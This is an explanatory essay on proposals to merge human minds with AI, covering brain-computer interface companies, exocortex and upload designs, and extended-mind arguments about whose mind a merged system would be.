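# Merging humans with AI: enhanced people, or AI systems with human parts?

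## What a merger with AI is and who proposes it

Merging with AI means joining a human mind and an AI so closely that they think and act as one system. Several technology leaders, including Elon Musk and Sam Altman, propose it as a way for people to stay relevant once engineers build a superintelligence, a system that far exceeds the best human minds at nearly every intellectual task. They mostly have in mind the brain-computer interface (BCI), a device that reads signals from the brain, writes signals into it, or both. Some philosophers and futurists go further and consider running the mind as software.

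Merging competes with two other ideas. In self-enhancement, a person raises her own mental abilities, at the extreme until she is superintelligent, and does the thinking herself. In being served, she keeps roughly the abilities people have now while a superintelligence acts on her behalf, such as by finding a cure or drafting a contract, and gives her the result. A merged person would do some of the thinking but not all of it. It is not obvious that this is a distinct third option, and much of the dispute about merging is over whether it is.

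### Chalmers's four options

In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers asked what place humans would have in a world with AI systems far more intelligent than they are. He identified four possibilities: extinction, isolation, inferiority and integration. He chose among them by elimination, from the standpoint of human self-interest. He dismissed extinction at once. Under isolation, people would live with little or no contact with the AI systems, perhaps because one side had moved into its own virtual world. Chalmers likened this to a culture that cuts itself off and blinds itself to progress elsewhere.

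Inferiority means that humans share a world with superior AI systems. Chalmers suspected that this would not work, because the AI systems would run enormously faster than people, and he thought it would greatly diminish the significance of human lives. He allowed that it might seem better if the systems valued human happiness above everything else, but even then he much preferred to be their peer.

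That left integration, in which people become superintelligent themselves, by enhancing their brains or by emulating a brain on a computer and then enhancing the emulation. Chalmers (2014) wrote in *Mind Uploading* that people who want to match the speed and capacity of nonbiological systems will probably have to give up their biological core entirely, either by replacing it part by part or by scanning it whole and loading it into a computer.

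Chalmers's argument for integration gives no reason to want a link to an AI, except perhaps as a first step. By integration he means enhancing ourselves as far as possible, which doesn't require joining with a second mind. The implant companies propose to keep the brain and connect it to an AI, but by Chalmers's own reasoning about speed, the brain would remain the slow part of that pair. He also presented the preference for integration as a matter of self-interest. Morally, he thought, one could favor either enhanced humans or an objectively better new species.

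### From a phone to a shared thought

Physics World describes a BCI as hardware that records brain signals, most often the electrical signals of neurons, and software that converts them into commands for a computer, a phone or a robotic limb. An upload is a human mind run as software that reproduces the working of a particular brain, and it needs no living brain. In a hybrid upload, AI modules that were never part of that person's brain do some of the work, such as arithmetic or planning.

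These arrangements differ in how closely they join the person and the AI. Suppose someone has to cook dinner for eight people, one of whom cannot eat nuts. With a phone, she searches for recipes, reads them and decides. With a chatbot, she describes the guests and gets a menu, which she accepts or changes. With a BCI that only reads her brain activity, she would think the request instead of typing it, then read the menu on a screen. If the BCI could also write to her brain, the menu might come to mind the way a half-forgotten recipe does. In a shared thought process, she would make no request. When she began to think about dinner, the thinking would happen partly in her brain and partly in the AI, each correcting the other before she had a finished idea. As a hybrid upload, she could have the same experience without a brain, because the planning module would be one of the parts she thinks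 with.

In the strict sense, a human and an AI merge only when they share a thought process, whether in a brain or in an upload. Phones, chatbots and brain-computer interfaces (BCIs) that read brain activity are progressively faster ways to make requests of a separate system. BCIs that write to the brain are harder to classify, because the suggestions still come from a separate system but the user may no longer be able to tell them from her own ideas. People who talk about merging use the word for nearly all of these, so a claim that is true of a phone can easily be mistaken for a claim about a shared mind.

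### Who proposes it, and why

The hope of a close partnership between people and computers is older than any of the implants. In 1960 the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider published "Man-Computer Symbiosis", in which he imagined people and computers working through a problem together as it unfolded. The person would set the goals and judge the results, and the computer would do the routine work in between. Licklider conceded that machines might do the thinking alone in the distant future, so the partnership he described was temporary, though it might last a long time. Musk and Altman want the partnership to continue after superhuman AI arrives, which is a much more demanding goal.

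Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and longtime Google researcher, projects in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) and *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024) that humans and machines will merge by 2045, according to *Altman’s rumored brain interface startup chases thought-to-ChatGPT dreams* (Buntz, 2025). He also expects intelligence to grow a millionfold by then. If intelligence could be divided into shares, a person's current brain would supply about a millionth of the total. Kurzweil considers this growth good news, but it also raises the question of what purpose the brain's small share would serve.

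Musk's case for merging is the most widely known. He founded the implant company Neuralink in 2016, according to Vance's *The Merge*, a LIFE magazine story about the company's first patient. When Neuralink showed its technology to the public in July 2019, Musk said its ultimate goal was "a sort of symbiosis with artificial intelligence", the Los Angeles Times (2019) reported. Even benign AI would leave people behind, he argued in remarks quoted by The Rooster, but with a fast enough connection "we can go along for the ride" and have the option of merging. That phrase suggests a passive role for humans, which is at odds with his wish to keep them relevant. In Inverse's *Neuralink*, he called symbiosis "not a mandatory thing" and compared it to using a smartphone, but with a more direct link in place of moving fingers.

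On another occasion, Musk compared humanity's prospects with those of other primates. Once *Homo sapiens* had become much smarter than its relatives, it pushed them into small corners of the world, including cages, and he said the same could happen to people who share the planet with AI. Axios' *Elon Musk* also quotes him on a political motive, his wish for a "democratization of intelligence" instead of a monopoly. An implant might help with only one of these worries, since the first is about the standing of the whole species and the second is about which people control the AI. For example, if a single company ran the AI that everyone's implant connected to, people might keep up with the machines and still depend on a monopoly.

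By 2024 Musk's argument for merging with AI rested on bandwidth, the amount of information a channel carries per second. Fortune (2024) reported him saying that people communicate at a few bits per second and an AI can do so at terabits, so an AI would get bored waiting for them: "It's like talking to a tree." Neuralink's long-term purpose was therefore to increase human bandwidth. In a podcast interview the same year, he said Neuralink might reach a megabit per second in perhaps five years (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Elon Musk*). That would be an enormous gain for the person, but a terabit is a million megabits, so the person would still communicate about a million times more slowly than the AI. Musk's figures therefore give no reason to think that a faster link would make the two equals.

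Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has used the word far more loosely. *The Merge*, his 2017 blog post with the same title as Vance's story, said the process had already begun, because phones tell people what to do and when, social media feeds determine how they feel, and search engines decide what they think. In his view, a merge could take many forms, from electrodes in the brain to a very close friendship with a chatbot. He reported that most guesses in Silicon Valley put the merge between 2025 and 2075, but his own prediction was only that it would probably happen sooner than most people think.

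In each of those examples, a machine steers a person. Altman admitted that he found it very hard to resist what the algorithms pushed him toward, and that he had become extremely addicted to the internet until he made an effort to fight it. None of this is a merger in the strict sense, because a person and a news feed don't think as one system. But the examples do support the point that a connection can grow closer while the person has less control over it.

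Altman favored merging further because he expected two species that both want to be dominant to come into conflict, and he called joining them into one team "probably our best-case scenario". The alternative he saw was that humans would serve as the "biological bootloader" for digital intelligence, like the small program that starts a computer and then has nothing left to do. At a press dinner in August 2025, Buntz reports, he described a more modest link that he would like for himself. He wanted to think something and have ChatGPT respond, and said he might want the link to be "read-only". This would be a convenient way to use ChatGPT without typing, but all of ChatGPT's thinking would still happen in ChatGPT.

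Altman has since co-founded a company, Merge Labs, to pursue the idea. In January 2026 it announced a first funding round of 252 million dollars from investors including OpenAI, the investment firm Bain Capital and the video-game entrepreneur Gabe Newell. Altman co-founded it "in a personal capacity", according to OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026), though he also runs OpenAI. His business partners Alex Blania and Sandro Herbig joined him, along with three researchers, Mikhail Shapiro of Caltech, Tyson Aflalo and Sumner Norman.

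The founders give different reasons for being involved. Blania told the interviewer in Core Memory's *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take On Fusing Humans* that he had been thinking about the possible arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI) in the very near future. He came to believe that a device that helps people imagine and understand more is "equally important as AGI itself", because it makes the technology meaningful to them. Shapiro wants to reach many more neurons than today's devices do, with much less surgery, so that many more people can benefit. Norman is drawn to the work because everything a person perceives or does passes through the brain, and a device that touches only one region misses most of that experience.

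OpenAI's explanation is narrower than the new company's name suggests. It describes BCIs as a more direct way for people to express what they want, and as a natural way for anyone to "interact with AI", which implies that the person and the AI remain separate. AI would also interpret the user's intent from limited and noisy signals, so even in this modest version, what a person expresses would depend partly on an AI's interpretation.

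Other proposers expect competition to push people into merging. The entrepreneur D. Scott Phoenix, who spent years building AI, told the TED conference in Vancouver in April 2026 that humanity is close to its "next major transition, the merger of humans and AI". He predicted that a colleague will get the chip first and that the rest will hold out for a while, as they did with the smartphone, then give in because "the advantages of integration will be hard to compete with". Both quotations come from a news report republished by the Center for Genetics and Society (2026). Biologists use "major transition" for events such as the one in which a cell took in a bacterium that came to supply its energy, and the TED summary of Phoenix's talk, *Why humans should merge with AI*, similarly says that people need to "eat the AI". The bacterium permanently lost its independence, so in a merger with AI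 it matters a good deal which side absorbs the other.

Phoenix's forecast is hard to reconcile with Musk's assurance that merging would be optional, since a choice is barely optional if people who decline it lose their jobs. Bloomberg's *Altman’s Merge Raises $252 Million to Link Brains and Computers* (2026) reports that Silicon Valley's entrepreneurs and investors also expect people to be willing, "and perhaps compelled", to augment their brains. According to Olson's *Boosting Your Brain With a Chip Carries a Price* (2026), Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's effort to build superintelligent systems, wants to put off having children until Neuralink or something like it can raise their intelligence.

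### What the companies have today

Of the companies discussed here, only Neuralink has implanted a device in people's heads. About a hundred people worldwide have received an implanted BCI in clinical trials, at least 21 of them from Neuralink, according to Infobae's *Exingeniero de Neuralink lanzó startup que compite con empresas de chips cerebrales* (2026). A month earlier, Oreskovic (2026), in *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup*, had put Neuralink's total at roughly a dozen. The recipients are patients, and the implants let them control a computer. Musk's forecasts go well beyond that. In a remark that circulated on social media in June 2026, he reportedly promised "superhuman cybernetic abilities", along with speech for people who cannot speak, sight for people who have lost their eyes, and walking for the paralysed, according to The News International's *Musk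 claims Neuralink could give humans superhuman abilities* (2026).

Merge Labs has no device to test on people. Its founders plan to detect the activity of neurons with ultrasound, using proteins that would make the neurons easier to detect. Most of the technology does not yet exist in a form that doctors could use. Core Memory notes that no current gene therapy could spread the proteins widely enough through the brain, and that a dose for one adult would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars or more. Blania says the work will probably take many years. The company plans to start with medical trials and has not said what it will eventually sell.

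Kurzweil's new venture is at an even earlier stage. On 2 September 2026 he joined Subsense, a company in Palo Alto, as an adviser on its products and vision, and said at an event that day that he wanted to merge the smartphone with the brain. Subsense intends to send charged nanoparticles into the brain through the nose and control them with magnetic coils in a cap. Kurzweil said in a written statement, reproduced in International Business Times' *AI Pioneer Ray Kurzweil Joins Startup Building Brain Interface*, that he valued the approach for its potential to avoid surgery. Oreskovic reports that the company has so far raised 27 million dollars, run some experiments on mice, and shown visitors a cap that does not work.

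Bridge Neurotech, the newest entrant, says less about merging. It launched publicly on 7 October 2026 with $13.5 million for an ultrasound BCI that needs no surgery, and it will license its chips from Butterfly Network, as Constantin (2026) reports in *‘The pieces are finally in place’*. During his doctorate, its founder, Will Biederman, designed a chip that Neuralink licensed for its first implants, and he later started the non-profit Forest Neurotech with Norman and Aflalo. Infobae traces both Bridge and Merge Labs to that group. Biederman's stated aim is a wearable device that far more people could use than an implant, though using one would not necessarily mean merging with AI.

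Norman says restoration and augmentation "live on a continuum", so the medical devices that restore lost functions today will eventually create new ones. This is plausible for the hardware, since an electrode or an ultrasound probe can work in a healthy person as well as in a patient. It is much less clear that such devices could improve the mind. A patient who regains control of a cursor can do what anyone with a working hand can do, which is little evidence that the same device would help a healthy person think better. Devices that write into the brain can so far evoke simple perceptions or nudge learning, according to Buntz's summary, but they are far from being able to deliver a thought.

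Vance's account of Noland Arbaugh shows the distance clearly. A swimming accident had left Arbaugh paralysed from the neck down, and in January 2024 he became the first person to receive Neuralink's implant. Vance describes him as having AI "fused right into his brain". The implant lets him move a cursor by thinking, and he uses it to browse the web, send messages and play chess. Arbaugh is clearly the one playing, since he studies the board and picks the move, and the computer shifts the piece.

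Suppose the link also ran the other way, and a chess program far stronger than Arbaugh helped choose his moves. His game would improve. But would his share of the thinking still affect the moves, or would the program play as well, or better, without him? And would the player be Arbaugh with a new talent for chess, or a chess program with Arbaugh attached?

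## Designs for joining a brain or an upload to an AI

If a chess program helped Arbaugh play, how much of the game was still his would depend on where the program entered his thinking. It could suggest moves from outside, work as an extra part of his brain, or do a job that part of his brain used to do. Engineers have built simple versions of the first arrangement. The other two have only been proposed, so the case for them relies on neuroscience and on philosophical arguments about replacing parts of the brain.

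### A brain linked to a separate AI

In the simplest design, the brain and the AI remain two systems and a BCI carries messages between them. The BCI's software, called the decoder, uses the activity of neurons to infer what the user is trying to do and passes this to the AI. The AI runs on its own computers and returns the result on a screen or, if the BCI can write to the brain, by stimulating neurons.

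With such a link, Arbaugh could get a second opinion on a chess position. The decoder would pass his request to the chess program, which would search through possible continuations and send back a move. He would then compare it with the move he had in mind. The decision would happen in his brain, because he would make the request and judge the result.

It could easily move elsewhere, though. Arbaugh might stop comparing, because the program is nearly always right. The decoder might also do more than translate. Under shared control, the user's signals and an AI's predictions together determine the action, so a decoder that receives an unclear signal could pick the move the program rates highest. Arbaugh would see a piece go roughly where he wanted it and might never know that the program had chosen the move.

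This design can work with few connections, because each side thinks separately and they exchange only requests and results. Sotala and Valpola (2012), in *Coalescing Minds*, give examples from the implants of their time. An array of 96 electrodes let a person control devices and a robotic hand by thought alone. Cochlear implants, with typically 16 to 22 electrodes, let many users understand everyday speech without visual cues. Newer brain implants have more electrodes, but a shared thought process would need a connection with far greater capacity.

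### An exocortex

Sotala and Valpola, two computer scientists in Finland, proposed connecting brains through an exocortex, an artificial extension that works with the brain as the brain's own parts work with each other. They mainly wanted to join people to other people, but an AI could take the place of one of the people. For example, an economist joined to a physicist might notice a link between their fields that neither could see alone, without having to guess which parts of physics to ask about.

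The user would carry the device, and a BCI with very many connections would link it to the cortex, the brain's outer layer. It would be of little use at first, because the brain and the device would each have to learn from experience what the other's signals mean. Sotala and Valpola expect this to take at least days and more likely months or years, like learning a skill or recovering from a brain injury. After that, some of the person's thinking would take place in the device. Sotala and Valpola doubt that this would feel like anything in particular, since people aren't aware now of where in the brain their thinking happens.

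"Biased competition", a theory of how the brain directs attention, would unify the two. Suppose a woman glimpses a dark shape under a hedge that could be a dog or a rubbish bag. Both interpretations compete in the areas of her cortex that process vision. If she also hears a growl, the areas that process sound send signals that favor the dog, and that interpretation wins. Cortical areas bias each other like this all the time, so at any moment they tend to represent the same object or event, and she attends to it.

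An exocortex would join this competition. If it detected a drawstring on the shape, its signals might bias her visual areas toward seeing a bag. Her memory that the neighbors keep a dog might then bias the exocortex toward the dog. Sotala and Valpola require enough connections in both directions for either side to change what the other represents.

A decision made this way is spread across the brain and the device. If Arbaugh had an exocortex and it detected a threat to his queen, he would notice the threat himself, without receiving a message about it. His brain and the device would do the same kind of work, and each one's share in his decisions would depend on how often it prevailed. If the device nearly always prevailed, his brain would mostly follow it.

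However, the device in this proposal is extra cortex, not a superintelligence. Today's chess programs and chatbots were not designed to compete with brain areas over what to represent, so engineers would have to build an AI that does this or connect an ordinary AI to the brain through the exocortex. In the second case, the exocortex would deliver answers that a separate system had worked out, so the result would again be a brain linked to an AI, though with a much better connection.

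### How many connections a shared mind needs

Sotala and Valpola estimate the size of the connection from the corpus callosum, the bundle of 200 to 250 million nerve fibers that joins the two halves of the brain. Surgeons sometimes cut it to treat severe epilepsy, which they think leaves two conscious minds in one head, each with its own knowledge, preferences, attention and control of movement. By their reasoning, connecting two brains should combine two minds into one, and would need a similar number of fibers, probably at least millions.

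The case of a patient known as BT suggests that a much smaller bundle can be enough. *No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy* (Bekir, Hopf and colleagues, 2025) compared him with three people whose corpus callosum had been completely cut in surgery. BT still had about a centimeter of his, at the back. The researchers expected the halves of his brain to share visual information and little else. But when a tester touched a finger on one of his hands, he could indicate the matching finger on the other hand ten times out of ten. The other three patients managed 3 of 8, 4 of 30 and 0 of 3. One of them could accurately locate touches on her left hand but said she felt nothing when she held an object in it, because the half of her brain that speaks had no access to what the other half felt.

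The tests were short and BT is one person, but brain scans of the same group of patients support the same conclusion, according to *Full interhemispheric integration sustained by a fraction of posterior callosal fibers*. The University of Cologne's press release about the scans, *‘Split-brain’ study*, says "just a few fibres" are enough. But the whole corpus callosum is only several centimeters long, so the piece BT kept could still hold millions of fibers, and the finding doesn't rule out Sotala and Valpola's lower figure.

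BT's case is also easier than that of an exocortex, because the two halves of his brain had worked together for 22 years before the operation and had about six more years to adapt before the tests. Some earlier patients with a similar remnant still had partial disconnections when researchers tested them within six months of surgery. Bekir and colleagues think the brain may need time to reroute its signals, though those patients may also have kept less of the bundle. A narrow connection can evidently keep a mind unified. It is harder to know whether one could unify a brain with a device that has never been part of it, and no patient's case has tested this.

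### Three assumptions about the cortex

For the exocortex, Sotala and Valpola also assume that nearly all of the cortex runs variations of one basic algorithm, so engineers would not have to work out hundreds of different circuits before building a first version. Their best evidence comes from experiments on young animals. When surgeons connected fibers carrying signals from the eyes to the area that normally processes sound, that area developed visual representations.

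Neuroscientists still disagree about how uniform the cortex is. *Prediction of future input explains lateral connectivity in primary visual cortex* cites wiring patterns that recur across many areas, but calls how similar the areas are "an enduring question". The cells also differ more between areas than we would expect if the whole cortex ran a single algorithm. In *Intrinsic neuronal diversity as a substrate for cortical area specialization*, Feyerabend, Pommer and colleagues (2026) recorded from 535 neurons in marmosets, which are small monkeys, in a visual area and a prefrontal area involved in working memory and control. In the upper layers, the typical excitatory neuron needed more than three times as much current to fire in the prefrontal area as in the visual one. One common type of inhibitory neuron needed less current in the prefrontal area. *Single-cell multiomic human brain atlas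 reveals regulatory drivers of cortical regionality*, an atlas built from more than three million cells, also found that gene regulation varies between regions.

These differences don't refute the assumption, since one circuit can do different jobs at different settings. *Clustering and Principal Component Analysis as Distinct Computational Regimes* describes a model in which the same kind of circuit represents things through either a single winning cell or the joint activity of many cells, depending on how strongly its inhibitory neurons feed back. But engineers would have to find the right settings for each area, and the device might not learn them all by itself. According to *Developmental maturation of millimeter-scale functional networks across brain areas*, current evidence suggests that genes give each area a broad identity before experience refines it. A generic patch of artificial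 cortex is therefore a less promising starting point than Sotala and Valpola hoped.

Their second assumption is that scientists already understand fairly well how the cortex processes information and produces attention. The part about attention has held up. *The role of event understanding in guiding attentional selection in real-world scenes* calls biased competition, an account of attention, "a widely supported approach" with thirty years of work behind it. But scientists do not yet understand cortical processing that well. *A detailed theory of thalamic and cortical microcircuits for predictive visual inference* describes the functional logic of cortical circuits, which an exocortex would have to reproduce, as "an unsolved problem in neuroscience".

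Even the theory of attention leaves out things a designer would need, such as timing. The experiments in *Gamma-band synchronization between neurons in the visual cortex* indicate that the brain processes signals effectively only if they arrive in step with the rhythm of the receiving neurons. An exocortex that sent the right signal to the right cell at the wrong moment might have little influence.

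Attention also involves more than the cortex. In *Neuronal Features of Visual Attention in the Mouse Superior Colliculus*, Wang, Quaia and colleagues (2026) recorded attention-related activity in the superior colliculus, a structure below the cortex, that depended on what the mice had learned to treat as important. *Attention selectively enhances collision sensitivity* reports human brain scans in which the superior colliculus and other structures below the cortex responded to objects on a collision course only when the person was attending to them. A device connected only to the cortex would reach these structures only indirectly, if at all.

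Finally, Sotala and Valpola assume that the cortex can pass information from one area to another, which would let an exocortex gradually take over what the brain knows. They point out that new memories form in the hippocampus, a structure beneath the cortex, and later come to depend on the cortex. People can also keep functioning when they lose cortex slowly enough. But they acknowledge that an adult who suddenly loses the area responsible for color vision may never see color again.

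This is the weakest of the three assumptions. BT's recovery shows that signals can take a new route between areas that already held their own knowledge, but not that stored knowledge can move into a new area, let alone an artificial one. A complete transfer would also need replacements for the rest of the brain, as Sotala and Valpola point out.

### Replacing the brain part by part

Other proposals begin by replacing the brain's own parts rather than adding new ones. Chalmers describes a procedure called nanotransfer, in which a tiny device attaches itself to a single neuron. The device learns how the neuron responds to its inputs and which other neurons it connects to. Once it can simulate the neuron well enough, it takes the neuron's place, perhaps using a radio link to a computer outside the head that does the processing. It then moves on to the next neuron, until a computer does everything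 the brain used to do and the person is an upload.

Chalmers also considers a coarser version, in which a silicon circuit replaces one percent of a man's brain each month for a hundred months. The man should notice nothing, because each circuit responds exactly as the tissue it replaced did. Chalmers argues that the man would also stay conscious. It seems very unlikely that his consciousness would vanish when a single neuron was replaced. If it faded slowly instead, he would at some point describe a vivid sunset while experiencing almost no color, without realizing that anything was wrong. Chalmers finds both outcomes much harder to believe than the man's consciousness remaining intact.

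All of this holds only if the new parts are "functional duplicates" of the old ones, a condition Chalmers himself states. He also assumes that a computer can reproduce what a neuron does. A part that adds a new ability is not a functional duplicate. Suppose a woman is slow at mental arithmetic and often gets 17 times 24 wrong. A faithful copy of the tissue she uses for sums would be just as slow and make the same mistakes. A circuit that instantly returned 408 would give her a new ability, and the rest of her brain would receive signals it had never received before.

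Nanotransfer by itself is therefore not a merger with AI. The artificial parts only do what the neurons did, so the person makes decisions as before, on different hardware. She doesn't become faster during the transfer, because each new part has to match the speed of the remaining neurons. The speed that Chalmers wants would become available only after the last neuron was replaced, when the whole system could run faster at once.

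The argument from gradual replacement assumes that each new part does what the old one did, so it doesn't apply to an AI module that does something new. The man in Chalmers's example is supposed to notice nothing because his behavior never changes. Someone who acquires a planning module will behave differently, because the module is meant to change how they plan. A series of small improvements can also add up to a system that works nothing like the original brain, while even a hundred faithful replacements would leave it working just as before.

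Chalmers treats enhancement as a separate question for this reason. He thinks a person could survive even a change to a wholly different mental architecture if it happened one component at a time and each stage was reasonably continuous, psychologically, with the one before. Prinz (2013), summarizing Chalmers, likewise separates the claim that chips would preserve consciousness from the claim that gradual change would preserve the self. A merger needs the second claim, which is much less exact. An engineer could test whether a circuit copies a neuron, but there is no agreed measure of reasonable continuity, and what would make the result the same person is also disputed.

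### An upload with AI modules

Modules would be added to an upload in software. Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, imagines that researchers learn to isolate the parts of an uploaded mind that do particular jobs and connect them to parts from other minds. The parts might need training before they could communicate, and common standards would help. Uploads could then buy time on an arithmetic module to do their accounts, or hire a language module to put their thoughts into words. Eventually they could leave decisions about their personal lives to "certified executive-modules" that read their goals and manage their affairs. Competition might push uploads to do all of this even if they didn't want to.

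Bostrom's modules might come from other people's minds, but the same connections would also work with an AI. Suppose Ines, an upload, gets a job offer in another city. While every part of her mind is still copied from her brain, she remembers a winter when she was 24 and alone in a new place. She thinks of three options: accept, refuse, or ask for a trial period. She imagines each one, weighs the job against living near her sister's children, and asks for the trial period.

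Now an AI module replaces her memory. It holds everything she remembered, along with the city's rents and the employer's record, and ranks it all by how useful it is likely to be. The lonely winter ranks low and never comes to mind. Ines still thinks of the options and chooses among them, so the parts copied from her brain still make the decision. But they work only with what the module selects, and she might accept a job she would have refused if she had remembered that winter.

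Next, she replaces her planning with a module that works through thousands of plans, including one she would never have thought of, in which she does the job from home and travels one week a month. The module shows her the best five, and she still makes the final choice. This is a gain, but the module needs a standard for what makes a plan good in order to pick those five. If the standard is a copy of her own, the module screens plans roughly as she would have. If it is the module's own, she has handed over part of the evaluation along with the planning.

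Last, Ines replaces evaluation. A module that only copied her judgment would be a functional duplicate and would change nothing. A module with better judgment, such as Bostrom's executive module, would take her goals of interesting work and a close family, calculate how best to serve both, and choose. The module would now make the decision, and what remained of Ines would supply the goals. She might contribute less than that suggests, because people often find out how much they want something only while weighing it against something else. Ines may not have known how much she would miss the children until she imagined leaving them.

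The order of the replacements also matters. Replacing a person's memory or planning changes the information and options that reach her, but she still makes the decision until her evaluation is replaced. If Ines had replaced only her evaluation, she would still have remembered the winter and thought of the trial period, but a module would have made the choice.

Bostrom allows that mixing modules might not work well. An arithmetic module may have to fit the language module, and both may have to fit the one that makes decisions. The most efficient mind could then still be a complete one of roughly human scope, but he sees no strong reason to count on this. Even if modules did have to fit together closely, the human parts might still be replaced. If the planner's best plans had thousands of branches, Ines could not judge them, so she would get little out of the planner until she also bought the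 evaluator designed to go with it.

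## Arguments about whose mind the result would be

After Ines bought a module to evaluate her options, she supplied little more than goals, and it became hard to say who was making her decisions. The same doubt arises about any merged system. It could be a human agent who uses AI as a tool, an AI system with a human component, or a new agent made of both, or there may be no definite answer. An agent here is anything that has goals and a picture of the world, and acts on both together.

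Philosophers have several criteria for choosing among these answers, most of which they developed for other purposes, such as deciding whether a notebook can be part of someone's memory or whether a court can hold an opinion of its own. Three people who have each received a job offer in another city make useful test cases.

Ruth has a BCI that connects her to an AI. She asks it about rents and the employer by thinking the question, considers the answers, and decides. Karl's AI follows his affairs and proposes complete plans, such as taking the job and renting a flat near the station. A decoder detects a signal in his brain that means yes or no, and the AI carries out whatever he accepts. Ines is the hybrid upload described earlier, at the stage when AI modules did her planning but she still had all her human feelings and chose by them.

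Whether the original person survives is a separate question. Chalmers imagines that a man called Dave is uploaded while his brain and body stay intact, leaving two conscious beings, BioDave and DigiDave. DigiDave contains no AI modules and thinks just as Dave did, so he is as human an agent as an upload can be. But it is natural to say that he isn't Dave, because BioDave is still there, with Dave's friends and possessions. A person could also survive without being the one who acts. If an implant overrode everything a man tried to do, he would still be alive, remember his childhood and hate his situation.

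### When a device is part of a mind

The best-known argument that a mind can include things outside the head starts from the video game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. Players can rotate a shape in their imagination, which takes about a second, or press a button to rotate it on the screen, which takes about 0.3 seconds. They often press the button to find out whether the shape fits. Clark and Chalmers (1998), in *The extended mind*, add a player from the future whose neural implant rotates shapes as fast as the computer does. The implant seems to do part of that player's thinking. The button does the same job, and the only obvious difference is that it is outside the skull.

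"The Extended Mind", a paper by Andy Clark and David Chalmers, concludes that if we would count a process as part of someone's thinking when it happened in her head, we should count it wherever it happens. Philosophers call this the parity principle.

Clark and Chalmers then extend the argument from thinking to beliefs. Inga wants to visit a museum, remembers that it is on 53rd Street, and goes there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he needs to know in a notebook he always carries. He looks up the address and goes to 53rd Street too. According to Clark and Chalmers, Otto believed that the museum was on 53rd Street even before he opened the notebook, just as Inga believed it before she thought about it.

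Clark and Chalmers list four features that make the notebook part of Otto's mind. He rarely acts without consulting it when it is relevant, he can get at the information easily, and he automatically endorses what he finds there. He also consciously endorsed each entry in the past, which is why it is in the notebook. They consider the first three features crucial but are unsure about the fourth, since people may acquire some beliefs without noticing.

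Applied to Musk's argument about bandwidth, this account implies that a faster link would get Ruth her answers sooner but would not by itself make the AI part of her mind. She would also have to rely on the AI and trust it. Clark and Chalmers describe Inga's friend Lucy, whose memory has only a poor connection to the rest of her brain. Lucy may be slower to recall the address, but she still believes that the museum is on 53rd Street.

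Being outside the original brain doesn't count against a device either. Clark and Chalmers imagine plugging modules into the brain, such as one for extra short-term memory, and hold that the resulting processes would be just as cognitive "as if they had been there all along". By this standard, if Ines's planner is always available and she trusts it, it is part of a mind in the same way her memories are.

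If a device is part of someone's mind, though, whoever can change the device can change the mind. Clark and Chalmers imagine a twin of Otto who once wrote down 51st Street by mistake. His brain is the same as Otto's, but he has a different belief because his notebook is different. They leave open whether Otto would believe an entry that someone else had slipped in. People would rarely tamper with a notebook, but companies often update their AI systems, and an update could give Ruth a new belief overnight.

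The parity principle can also show that planning done by an AI is part of some mind's thinking, but not whose mind that is. Clark later wrote that the organism, and the brain within it, "remains the core and currently the most active element" of an extended system. *Extended Cognition and the Internet* challenges this assumption and describes "human-extended machine cognition", in which the machine is at the center. Karl's case could fit either description. If a circuit that answered yes or no to plans would count as part of the AI's thinking, then by parity Karl, who does the same job, also counts as part of it.

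### The pencil and the mathematician

Adams and Aizawa argue in *Defending the Bounds of Cognition* that Clark confuses being connected to a mind with being part of one. They illustrate this with a joke about a pencil that thought that 2 + 2 = 4 "because it was coupled to the mathematician." The mathematician needs the pencil to do long sums, and the two constantly affect each other, but only the mathematician is thinking.

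Clark replies in *Coupling, Constitution and the Cognitive Kind* that no single neuron thinks either. Asking why one cell in a monkey's brain thought it saw a spiral would be just as silly as asking why a pencil had a thought. The claim is only that a pencil or a cell can be part of a system that thinks, not that it has thoughts of its own.

This answers the joke, but we still need some way to tell which connected things are parts. Adams and Aizawa want a "mark of the mental", something that makes a process cognitive wherever it occurs. One of their candidates is meaning that doesn't depend on convention. They think Inga's memory is about the museum by itself, whereas the ink in Otto's notebook is about the museum only because people have agreed on how to read it. Piredda (2017), who sides with Clark, writes in *The Mark of the Cognitive and the Coupling-Constitution Fallacy* that Adams and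 Aizawa accept that a mind could in principle extend beyond the head but deny that any actually does.

An AI is a much better candidate for being part of a mind than a pencil is. It compares jobs, predicts what will happen and detects conflicts between plans, all through its own internal processes. Philosophers can still dispute whether its internal states mean anything by themselves, but they can hardly deny that it does something resembling thought.

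However, the more the AI's processing looks like thinking, the more natural it is to call it the AI's own thinking, which Ruth merely hears about. Clark and Chalmers don't see this as an obstacle. They allow that in an unusually close couple, one partner's beliefs could do for the other what the notebook does for Otto. But a wife who remembers her husband's appointments for him has her own mind, and the memory is hers even if it is also his. The same could be true of an AI, so its planning could be part of Ruth's mind without belonging to her alone.

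### Trusting a chatbot like a notebook

In 2025, Clark argued that generative AI systems can in principle be part of an extended mind, according to *Doom Researching* (2026). He also called for "extended cognitive hygiene", meaning habits that help people decide which mental work to hand over and when to trust the results. In an interview that Downes quotes, Clark says he expects people to get used to extending their minds through more personalized AI.

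Automatic endorsement is the condition that gives critics the most grounds for objection. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) points out that Otto does not fact-check his notebook, while the users of a language model should check what it tells them. If Ruth checks the AI's claims about rents, she is using it well, but her checking means that it is "consulted, not extended". If she accepts whatever it tells her, it meets Clark and Chalmers's condition, but she is using it badly. The paper prefers an earlier term, "AI extenders", from Hernández-Orallo and Vold (2019). An extender doesn't need automatic endorsement, and unlike a notebook it adapts to the user and has abilities of its own. This creates a greater risk than with a notebook that the user's own ability will waste away or that someone will manipulate her through the extender.

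Defenders of Clark could answer that people don't trust everything in their own heads either. Inga might remember the address, feel unsure and check a map, but the memory would still be hers. Perhaps a device only has to be something its user trusts unless she has a reason for doubt. That seems a fair correction, and it would let a reliable AI count as part of Ruth's mind even if she occasionally checked it. But Ruth can only find out how far to trust the AI by judging it from outside, as she would judge an adviser.

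A BCI that writes to the brain could take this judgment away from her. If its suggestions felt like her own ideas, she would endorse them automatically, because she would not know there was anything to check. The AI would meet the conditions for being part of her mind better than any chatbot does, and she would have less control over it.

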